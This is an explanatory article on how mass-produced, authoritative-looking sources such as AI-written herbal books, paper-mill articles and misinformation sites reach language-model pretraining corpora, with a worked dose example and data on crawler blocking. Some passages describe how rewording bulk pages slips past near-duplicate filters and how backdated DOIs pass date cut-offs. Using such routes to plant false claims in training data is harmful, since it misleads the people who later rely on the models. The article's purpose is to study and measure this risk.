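# Authoritative-looking low-quality sources in pretraining data and how language models weigh them

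## How text becomes model knowledge, and what counts as a low-quality source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they can state about the world from text that their developers collect in bulk, mostly from the web. On well-covered topics, that text includes encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports as well as a lot of low-quality material. On some topics, nearly all of the text is low-quality material such as machine-generated books, fabricated papers, articles from state-run outlets, and fringe sites laid out like works of reference. Researchers disagree about what a model comes to treat as true on these topics, and much of the disagreement is about the details of how training works.

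### From web pages to weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus and adjust the weights slightly at each step so that the model predicts the next token better.

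Most developers disclose little about their corpus beyond its size and main sources, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and releases its Olmo models with all their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. A token in its web text averages about four and a half characters. Other corpora are larger. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model, gives a target of roughly 20 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. No staff could read this much text, so developers select and clean it automatically.

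Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its October 2026 release alone holds 2.16 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of the archive. In Olmo 3, Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of the training tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

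The archive is an unrepresentative sample of the web. Baack explains that the crawler favours pages on domains that many other sites link to, and that the organisation deliberately keeps objectionable material, such as hate speech, because some researchers want to study it. Whoever trains a model is therefore responsible for sorting good text from bad.

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents, many of them repeat captures of the same page. They cut these to 38.8 billion using simple rules about length, symbols, spam phrases and language. None of those rules concerns whether a page is accurate. They then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed passages that recur across pages, such as standard headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion.

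The near-copy step matters most for mass-produced text. It uses MinHash, which estimates what share of short word sequences two documents have in common and flags the pair if that share passes a threshold. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), this catches lightly paraphrased or reordered text. Thorough rewording can bring a pair below the threshold. Posting one page a thousand times therefore achieves little, but someone who has a machine write a thousand different pages around the same claim may well get most of them into the corpus. When the Olmo team found a cluster of near-copies, it kept the most recently crawled one, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

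A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant showing the model examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewarding it for good answers to a range of prompts, including problems whose solutions a program can check. Post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 for pretraining. Most of the facts a model knows therefore come from pretraining, although post-training can change which of them it repeats.

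After training, a model no longer has the documents it learned from, only their effect on its weights. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which a search tool fetches documents and places them in the prompt. Text in the prompt can conflict with what the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a factual question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London", and cites earlier work in which models often kept to the memorised answer. A retrieved page can arrive with its domain, date and author, but a claim in the weights has no page attached, so any judgement about its source had to happen during training, if it happened at all. An experiment on how a model weighs documents in its prompt is therefore only indirect evidence of how it weighed documents during training.

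### Why answers should follow the proportions

Suppose that 40 documents in a pretraining corpus discuss an obscure herbal supplement. Six are sound and give the daily dose as 0.3 g. The other 34 are mass-produced sources, meaning text that someone made in bulk, by machine or template, with little or no checking. These give the dose as 3 g, which is ten times too much.

In this example, all 40 documents differ enough in wording to survive deduplication. This assumption matters because if the 34 had been copies of one page, only one copy would have remained, and documents giving the right dose would have outnumbered it six to one. At the average length of a web page in the Olmo pool, the 40 documents total about 34,000 tokens, or about six billionths of the Olmo 3 training mix, which is too little for anyone assembling the corpus to notice.

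Pretraining scores each prediction by its loss. If the model gives probability p(t | s) to the token t that actually follows the context s, the loss on that token is −log p(t | s), which is small when the model gave the token a high probability and grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as the average of this loss over the corpus:

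L(p) = average over contexts s, and over the tokens t that follow s, of −log p(t | s)

A standard result is that L is smallest only when the model's predictions match the corpus's own distribution, so that in each context the model gives every token a probability equal to the frequency with which it follows that context in the corpus. This is because L equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

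For the supplement, treat the dose as a single token and let q be the probability that the model gives to 3 g. Since 34 of 40 documents is 85%, the average loss is

L(q) = −0.85 ln q − 0.15 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.85/q = 0.15/(1 − q), so q = 0.85. The loss is therefore lowest, at about 0.42, when the model puts 85% on the wrong dose. Splitting the probability evenly would give a loss of 0.69, and putting 85% on the correct dose would give 1.64. Overconfidence also raises the loss, to 0.70 if the model puts 99% on the wrong dose.

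The calculation does not account for whether a dose is correct. Counting alone gives the wrong dose a probability of 85%, and an assistant that always chooses its most probable answer would print 3 g every time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states more generally that minimising this loss makes a model's output probabilities reflect the frequencies in its training data.

Saunshi and colleagues note that limits of optimisation, data and model capacity keep real models from reaching the minimum loss. With only 40 documents to learn from, a model might learn neither dose and produce a third. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the corpus contained no errors, so a wrong dose does not by itself prove that it came from a bad source.

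A subtler but more important gap in the argument is that the result applies to each context separately. If the six sound documents all open like entries in a pharmacology handbook, the best possible model gives 0.3 g after an opening of that kind and 3 g after one that resembles a shop page. Both predictions accurately reflect the corpus. A user's plain question resembles neither opening and may occur nowhere in the corpus. If it doesn't, the mathematical result does not cover it, and the answer depends on how the model generalises from the contexts it did see. With no other influences, the natural default is to give each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the documents, but the training loss does not require this.

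Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the default directly by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed the same false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the incorrect solutions being slightly shorter. When incorrect solutions made up 60% of the data, the models preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and when they made up 80%, the models preferred them in 90%.

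When random errors were as frequent as correct solutions, a model with 86 million parameters (individual weights) still assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, so frequency did not entirely determine the result even in this simplified setting. These models are far smaller than commercial ones and learned little besides arithmetic and algebra, so the experiment is only a check on the default. The 34 supplement documents all agree on 3 g, which makes them more like the consistent false rule than like random errors.

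### Apparent credibility and reliability

So far the two groups of documents differ only in number and accuracy, but they would also differ in appearance. A text's apparent credibility consists of its signs of authority, such as technical language, citations, named institutions, and the format of a book or journal. This is separate from its reliability, which is whether its claims tend to be true.

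Coverage of the November 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, includes real examples of three of the four combinations of apparent credibility and reliability. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people on Twitter and reddit tried to link the gunman to "Antifa", the left-wing protest movement. Their posts had little apparent credibility and were unreliable. Within hours Newsweek, an established magazine, ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search pages shortened it to "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". The shortened headline looked credible but was false. The fact-checking site Snopes then published a report on the rumour that looked credible and was reliable. An invented example of the fourth combination, a reliable source with little apparent credibility, is an unsigned, misspelt forum post in which a pharmacist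 gives the supplement's dose correctly.

Here, a low-quality source is one whose claims are unreliable, whatever it looks like. A model that sees only text can estimate reliability only indirectly, from how well a document agrees with other documents or from how accurate similar-looking text has been on other subjects. Apparent credibility, however, comes from features of the text itself, which experimenters can vary at will. *Formality is Favored* (2024), for example, used conflicting biographies of fictional people and varied their narrative style and spelling.

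Both kinds of indirect evidence are scarce on obscure topics. Golebiewski and boyd defined a data void as a search term for which the available relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Applied to language models, the term covers any topic with little or no credible text for a model to learn from.

Golebiewski and boyd later distinguished five kinds of data void, but one of their early examples shows the basic pattern. When they searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people, most of the first page of results came from services that generate a page for every town in the country. Nothing suggests that those pages were false, but they filled the results because hardly anyone had written anything else about the place, and a person with an agenda could have filled them as easily. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* lists supplement sellers,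 conspiracy theorists and "hate mongers" among the networks that were capturing search terms this way around 2016.

### How much a sound document would have to count

Suppose now that training does not treat all documents alike, and that each sound document about the supplement weighs w times as much as a mass-produced one. The right dose then gets a share of

6w / (6w + 34)

With w = 1, the right dose's share is the plain count, 15%. It rises to 35% with w = 3 and 64% with w = 10. The right dose has the larger share when 6w exceeds 34, so w must be greater than about 5.7. A 90% share would require a w of 51. The break-even value is the ratio of mass-produced to sound documents, which producers of the mass-produced pages can easily raise by publishing more. With 340 such pages instead of 34, w would have to exceed about 57.

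Developers can raise w deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues repeat web pages that score well on an automatic quality classifier, while trying not to repeat any one category of data more than about four to seven times. If the six sound documents appeared four times each and the others once, the right dose would get 41%, and with seven appearances it would get 55%. These figures assume that the classifier picks the right six. If the 34 pages carry footnotes and institutional names while the sound ones are plain forum posts, w could fall below 1. At w = 0.5, the right dose would get 8%.

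The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that training applies a constant weight of this kind, and a model does not simply tally documents. What it has learned about related plants, or about how large doses usually are, may matter more than anything in the 40 documents. It also matters what counts as internalizing the wrong dose. A model has internalized a claim when it treats the claim as true in answering related questions, which is a harder test than completing a familiar sentence. For example, a model that has internalized the wrong dose answers "ten" when a user asks how many 300-milligram capsules make up the daily dose.

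The example separates four current views fairly well. The first is that repetition decides the outcome, so w stays near 1 and the more common dose wins. The second is that models learn to give more weight to kinds of text that are accurate across many subjects, so w can rise well above the break-even point. The third is that plausibility and consistency matter most, so the success of 3 g depends mainly on how well it fits everything else the model has learned, regardless of the credentials of the pages that state it. The fourth is that the problem is a shortage of good text. With 60 sound documents instead of six, the right dose would get 64% even at w = 1.

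They disagree on three questions: whether a source's credentials influence a model more than repetition does when the two conflict, whether quality filters remove text that only looks authoritative, and whether fringe claims persist in larger models and after later training.

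## Machine-generated books and fabricated papers

Books and journal articles look more authoritative than most web pages, and until recently they took a long time to write. Language models have eliminated most of that time. In the supplement example, 34 mass-produced sources outnumbered six sound ones, and it is now easy to create a similar imbalance in the formats that readers trust most. There is less evidence on whether such text reaches pretraining corpora.

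### New books since 2022

The most careful count is by two economists, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They used Amazon's book search to count the new English-language ebooks listed each month from 2020 to 2025 in all 30 categories. The total stayed near 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon rounds large results, sometimes to the nearest ten thousand, but rounding cannot produce a threefold rise. Practical nonfiction grew fastest. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, new listings rose 9.1-fold for travel, 6.9-fold for sports and outdoors, and 5.3-fold for self-help.

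Traditional measures of publishing miss the surge because self-publishers often don't get an ISBN, the identifier behind the barcode on most books, or register their copyright. The number of ISBNs issued fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, and US copyright registrations for literary works didn't jump either. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy estimates that self-published titles in the United States rose from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025, when they made up about 85% of all titles published.

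Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, because an increase in the number of books does not prove that machines wrote them. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human. The share of books counted as AI was close to zero for 2020 to 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

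Two checks support these figures. The detector raised hardly any false alarms on books from 2020 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. The counts also lead to a similar figure without any detector. If 2022 averaged about 110,000 new ebooks a month and AI accounts for all the growth since, AI's share of a 300,000-book month is 190,000/300,000, or 63%.

Independent tests also suggest that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) gave it 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000, along with AI-written counterparts from four models, and it made no errors on either. However, they had tuned each detector's cut-off on the same passages, which inflates the measured accuracy. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 version at its default settings. Pangram flagged none of 495 human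 passages, but it missed 30 of 297 AI passages when the model had been told to imitate a particular author. Detector error is therefore more likely to have made the 60% too low than too high.

A detector estimates who or what wrote a passage and does not check its claims. Reimers and Waldfogel's results show that generated manuscripts face very few barriers to being listed for sale, but not that the new books are inaccurate, because the "quality" they measure is popularity, mostly the number of ratings a book collects. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but does not pass the declaration on to buyers. In September 2023 it limited authors to three new books a day, according to *Advertising with AI*, an essay on books written with ChatGPT. That still allows more than a thousand a year, and one man has 445 books on sale there.

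### Herbal remedies, self-help and foraging

Health books are closest to the supplement example. *82% of Amazon "Herbal Remedies" Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* (Fraiman, 2025) examined 558 paperbacks that appeared in that subcategory between January and September 2025. An AI detector flagged 455 of them, based mostly on introductions and first chapters from the free sample pages.

The study comes from Originality.ai, which sells the detector it used and gains from an alarming result. The company's page *Most Accurate AI Detector* lists a false-positive rate of 0.5% for the model, Lite 1.0.2. Epoch AI tested a different Originality.ai model and found a higher rate, with 19 of 495 human passages misclassified overall and 16 of 165 in fiction. Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, and no AI-written books missed, the true share would still be about 80%. Selection is a bigger worry,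 because Fraiman kept only paperbacks with an average of at least four stars, and the subcategory had at least four times as many new books as the sample. The excluded books could be better or worse.

Some of these books look very credible. *The Natural Healing Handbook* was the subcategory's bestseller for most of the summer of 2025, and by October it had 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars. Its page quoted praise from a plant medicine educator, an integrative medicine practitioner and the founder of a herbal journal. Fraiman concluded that these three people and the author do not exist. One buyer who wanted a recipe for balancing blood sugar found that the instructions used completely different ingredients from the list above them.

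The same company scanned 844 self-help books from Amazon's "Success" subcategory. PPC Land reports that 90% had likely AI text in the description, author biography or sample pages. The sample pages themselves were flagged in 77% of the books. That figure is more useful for training data, since some people write a book themselves and use a chatbot only for the sales copy.

There is no comparable count of foraging guides, but there are examples. The news site 404 Media found mushroom guides on Amazon that were probably written by ChatGPT, including two by an "Edwin J. Smith" who had no other books and no online presence as a forager. A poor description in such a guide could lead a reader to eat a poisonous species.

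Books like these also appear in Google Books, a catalogue that researchers use. For *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*, Maiberg (2024) searched it in April 2024 for "as of my last knowledge update", a stock phrase from ChatGPT's answers, and found dozens of books. Some were about chatbots and quoted the phrase deliberately, but most of those in the first eight pages of results appeared to be machine-written books on other subjects. A guide to Twitter marketing published in March 2024 described the site's verification rules as of September 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and changed them.

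Google told 404 Media that none of these books had affected its Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in print and then covered books up to 2019. It did not say whether it would filter out such books in future, and it left the reported ones in place. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, suggested that Google would train models on them, but 404 Media reported no evidence that this had happened.

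### Fabricated and formulaic papers

Paper mills, which write manuscripts and sell places on the author list, were producing fake papers before chatbots. They came to light in the 2010s and probably worked from templates in which only the technical terms changed. Early chatbot users were easier to catch because some left ChatGPT's stock phrases in their papers. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched that index for two such phrases and retrieved 227 papers. After reading them, they judged that 139 involved undisclosed chatbot use. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main citation databases and 19 were in journals inside them. The search finds only papers whose authors left a phrase in, so 139 is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the total.

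Later researchers have looked for subtler signs. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.65 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose steeply over that period, even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

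The classifier's accuracy was 0.91, but when most papers are genuine, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many flagged papers are genuine. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers and caught 87% of fakes, which would give the same accuracy on a balanced test, the true share of paper-mill articles would be about 6%, and nearly half of the flagged papers would be genuine. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share would be close to 10%. Scancar and colleagues set the threshold to keep false positives low. However, many of their genuine examples came from elite journals such as *Cell*, and ordinary genuine papers may look more like paper-mill articles than those do. They describe a flag as a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct. They also cite an earlier estimate that paper mills produced 3% of articles in biology and medicine as a whole.

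Invented sources are much rarer, at least in biomedicine. A review covered by CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. A citation list is therefore still fairly good evidence that the cited works exist, but little evidence of their quality.

A formulaic paper can do harm even if nothing in it is fabricated. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, describe many papers built on NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download. Each paper links one factor to one illness, even where several factors act together. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted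 papers that repeated an existing NHANES analysis with trivial changes, such as a slightly different age range. They found 411 between 2021 and July 2025. The yearly count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

The timing suggests that language models helped but does not prove it, so Maupin and colleagues tested whether models could have done so. They had chatbots reword published NHANES papers, altered the numbers to fit a slightly different group of patients, and ran the three resulting manuscripts through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use. Each manuscript took about two hours to produce. No single source matched more than 5% of any manuscript, which is within the range that editors usually ignore. Deduplication would very probably keep all three as well.

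One of their examples resembles the supplement case. Diaz-Amaya and colleagues analyzed NHANES data and found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappears after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Three simpler papers report the link without that adjustment. To outweigh them, training would have to give the better paper more than three times the weight of each of the others. Citations make the imbalance worse, since the simpler papers have 30 and the better one has 2. If each citation came from a different paper that repeated the finding, there would be 33 documents for the link and three against it, and each document against it would need more than 11 times the weight of each document for it.

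### From shop or repository to corpus

These studies establish where machine-written books and fabricated papers can be found and who could collect them, but none traced a particular book or paper into a particular training corpus.

Readers normally have to pay for the full text of an ebook, so a web crawler can reach only the description, the reviews and any free preview. Fraiman collected previews without buying the books, as did Reimers and Waldfogel, which shows that this text is openly available. Some of it probably enters web crawls, but this depends on how far Amazon blocks crawlers (see the next section). Developers could also license or buy ebooks in bulk, and such a collection would contain machine-written titles unless someone removed them.

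Scanned book collections are a documented route into training data, but so far mainly for old books. According to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025), Harvard released nearly a million library books to AI researchers in June 2025, some from as early as the 15th century. Old books like these contain plenty of outdated medicine but no text generated by chatbots.

Fabricated papers have a more direct route into pretraining data than machine-generated books do. At least one developer, the Olmo team, trains on academic PDFs on a large scale, and fabricated papers are often free to download. Haider and colleagues traced copies of 47 health and environment papers to 102 web addresses, including pages on ResearchGate, a social network for scientists. Extra copies give a crawler more chances to find a paper, though deduplication should then remove the duplicates. A later section discusses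 some nonsense phrases from published papers that have turned up in models' answers.

A more deliberate operation used Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *The Ghost Couple* that chatbots asked to invent an expert keep choosing the same names. One version of Anthropic's Claude answered with "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of 30 trials. The researchers searched Zenodo for two journals that have no entry in Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications, and found 1,655 papers attributed to them. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name.

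Each of the 1,655 papers has a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles. Their stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but registration records show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. A filter meant to exclude machine text by accepting only papers dated before ChatGPT would therefore let many of them into a corpus. Any service that collects DOI records can harvest them, but there is no sign yet that any has. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them.

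### Buying books printed before 2022

A printed copy is harder to backdate than a repository entry, and some AI companies have turned to printed books. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in 2026 that ISBNdb, a company known for its database of book records, now sources printed books for AI developers to scan. Advertised orders range from 1,000 to 1 million books (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*, ISBNdb argues that a book printed before 2022 predates the chatbot era and so cannot contain chatbot output. Scanning destroys the book because the spine has to be removed first.

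The reports do not name the laboratories that buy through ISBNdb, and the argument about contamination comes from the seller. Developers may want books for other reasons, such as long, edited text that no web crawl contains. Anthropic told Fortune that it buys books through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones, but did not say whether it prefers older editions.

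Even if the purchases are as large as the advertisements suggest, they solve only part of the problem. ISBNdb describes books as "curated, peer-reviewed, domain-specific human knowledge", but most books are never peer-reviewed, and people were writing unreliable herbals long before 2022. A cut-off date excludes machine-written books but not human error. Books from before the cut-off also can't cover anything discovered or invented since. For the supplement, old printed books would help only if a few of them gave the right dose.

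### Whether unread books matter

These books generally have very few readers, so one could object that they are unlikely to influence anything. In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel tested for AI, human-written books averaged 81.9 ratings and AI books 5.9. Part of this gap is due to age, since the AI books are newer, but it remains large among books released in the same month and category.

A crawler can collect a page for training data even if nobody has read it. Popularity matters only indirectly, through links, and Baack's account of Common Crawl suggests that the popularity of the whole site counts for a lot. An unread page on a heavily linked site such as Amazon or ResearchGate may be more likely to be collected than a pharmacist's careful page on a site with few incoming links.

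Even so, the total volume is small. A 1,000-word preview of every one of the ten million ebooks released from 2020 to 2025, including human-written ones, would add up to roughly 13 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the Olmo 3 mix. That would be negligible on a well-covered topic but could matter on a data void, since the supplement example requires only 34 documents.

But this market may not supply as many as 34 documents on one obscure supplement. If a crawler picked up one preview in 20, it would need 680 books that give the dose in their opening pages, and the entire herbal subcategory had perhaps 2,200 new titles in nine months. Machine-written herbals also seem to concentrate on familiar plants. In Fraiman's sample, flagged books that mention chamomile outnumber unflagged ones by about 3.4 to 1, while for basil the ratio is about 1.4 to 1. Two kitchen herbs are weak evidence about rare supplements,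 but they are consistent with the idea that machine text is most common where plenty of good text already competes with it.

The objection is much weaker for papers. Many are free in full, repositories exist so that other services can copy from them, and there may be very few papers on a narrow research question. Maupin and colleagues found six near-identical studies of one diet score and chronic kidney disease, all published within a year. Six open-access papers giving the supplement's dose as 3 g would already equal the sound documents in number.

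## Who is left in the web crawls

Pages that give the wrong dose can also become a larger share of crawled text without anyone writing new ones, if publishers of reliable text stop letting crawlers collect it. Since 2023 a large share of reputable news publishers have done so, many because they object to AI companies using their work without payment, but few unreliable sites have.

### How sites turn crawlers away

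Websites usually ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. Each set of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not fetch. Two lines can tell GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, not to fetch anything from the site. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for these files, says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and notes that the rules do not authorise or deny access.

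*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Both lists come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets by hand for political bias and accuracy. The reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, while the misinformation sites had low ratings for both and were also labelled as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. The researchers requested each robots.txt file from seven regions, kept the most permissive valid version, and searched it for the names of 63 AI-related crawlers.

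Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one of these crawlers from the entire site. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file, and a crawler may treat a missing file as permission. Among all working sites, with or without a valid file, the rates are about 58% and 7%.

The gap is recent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked old copies of the files in the Internet Archive and found that the reputable sites' rate was only 23% in September 2023. Between then and May 2025, the share of sites blocking CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, rose from 4.8% to 48.3% among reputable sites and from 1.0% to 3.1% among misinformation sites. Popular sites tend to block more, but popularity explains at most part of the gap, since ten of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites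 placed no limits on AI crawlers.

A site can also refuse a crawler's requests, whatever its robots.txt contains. Reputable and misinformation sites differ less in these refusals than in their robots.txt rules. When the researchers sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers didn't run this test for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so the robots.txt figures may overstate how much more open misinformation sites are to Common Crawl.

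Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar split among 3,668 news outlets. GPTBot was blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low. They used the same organisation's ratings, so their result supports the measurement but doesn't test whether the ratings are accurate. They also found that blocking is much less common beyond news. Among the million most visited websites, 10.6% block GPTBot, with rates of 9.0% for education sites and 4.0% for shopping sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) is a newer count of the 10,000 most popular sites. Of the 6,368 sites whose file AnswerIndex could retrieve, 17.8% block CCBot.

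Few ordinary sites opt out of AI training, and those that do may not have an owner who chose to. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites on the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German webs and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opt out. On the Czech list, 78% of the opt-outs are default settings that a platform or hosting company wrote for its customers, so they are weak evidence of how careful a site's owner is. Lawenda's main lists come from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, which includes those sites, 4.30% opted out.

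### The supplement after the withdrawals

Suppose publishers of the supplement documents blocked crawlers at the same rates as the news sites. Losing 60.0% of the six sound documents would leave an average of 2.4, and losing 9.1% of the 34 mass-produced ones would leave 30.9. The share of documents giving the wrong dose would rise from 85% to about 93%. For the two doses to get equal total weight, training would have to weight each sound document about 13 times as heavily as a mass-produced one, up from 5.7 times.

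This is best treated as an upper bound, because the 60.0% includes sites that bar even one of the 63 crawlers. A site that bars only the crawler from the AI search company Perplexity is still open to Common Crawl. At the May 2025 rates for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, 3.1 sound documents and 32.9 mass-produced ones remain, and the wrong dose's share is 91%.

News sites are also not typical of the sites where people write about herbal supplements. If the sound documents were on education sites and the others on shopping sites, and each group blocked GPTBot at the rate Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, the wrong dose would get 86%, hardly more than before. Blocking therefore matters mainly for claims about current affairs, where reputable news sites would otherwise supply much of the good text.

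The same averages do not show whether crawlers can collect previews of machine-written books from Amazon. Amazon is a shopping site, but it is also one of the most visited sites in the world, and 25.2% of the top thousand sites block GPTBot.

### Why a blocked site may still be in a corpus

All of these calculations assume that a block removes a site's text from the training data, but often the crawler copied the text before the block. Common Crawl's director explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the organization cannot edit an archive after publication. When asked to remove pages, Common Crawl leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Developers who use the old files still get the text.

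Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. A corpus that combines many years of crawls therefore loses mostly recent text. A page from 2019 may be good enough for a supplement that has been on sale for decades, but careful coverage of one that went on sale in 2025 may never have entered the archive.

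Publishers are trying to close this gap. In June 2026 the trade group Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' work and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). If publishers also got the old files withdrawn, the mix would shift more than it has so far. According to an investigation by The Atlantic, the archives also hold millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for (described in PPC Land, *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections*). Skrenta denies that the crawler goes behind paywalls.

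AI companies can also gain access to sites through licences. Some newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, have robots.txt files that admit OpenAI's crawlers and bar those of its competitors. According to Klonick and DiResta's *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), the discussion site Reddit has sold access to both OpenAI and Google, reportedly for $60 million to $70 million each. Blocks therefore affect a team that relies on free archives, as the Olmo team largely does, more than a company that can pay.

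Finally, a crawler's operator can ignore robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) found that compliance varied a lot between crawlers and fell as the rules became stricter. The crawlers that matter most for training seem to comply more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. ChatGPT uses a separate program to retrieve pages in response to users, and *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported that it reaches sites that disallow it. The text of those pages could still end up in training data if a company trains on its users' conversations.

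### What the corpora contain

Looking inside a corpus is more informative than counting blocks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with FineWeb, a large public corpus of English web pages made by cleaning and deduplicating Common Crawl's archives. Between its first release from 2020 and one from 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high ratings for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The comparison cannot separate the effect of blocking from other changes in the web or in the crawl. Their figures for highly partisan sites are harder to use because the results section gives a relative increase of 12.1% in those sites' share of FineWeb, while the discussion gives increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right.

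They also thought the withdrawals might lower the corpus's educational quality, which they measured with the classifier used to select FineWeb-Edu, but it rose slightly. Text that passed the classifier's threshold made up 8.3% of tokens on average before 2022 and 9.7% since. A developer who watched only this score would not notice that reliable news was disappearing.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, audited FineWeb for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They used State Media Monitor, a database that grades such outlets on seven levels by funding, ownership and editorial control. They reduced these to two levels, so Russia's RT counts as controlled and Britain's BBC as independent. They then extracted every page on the outlets' domains from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its multilingual counterpart. The resulting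 dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles.

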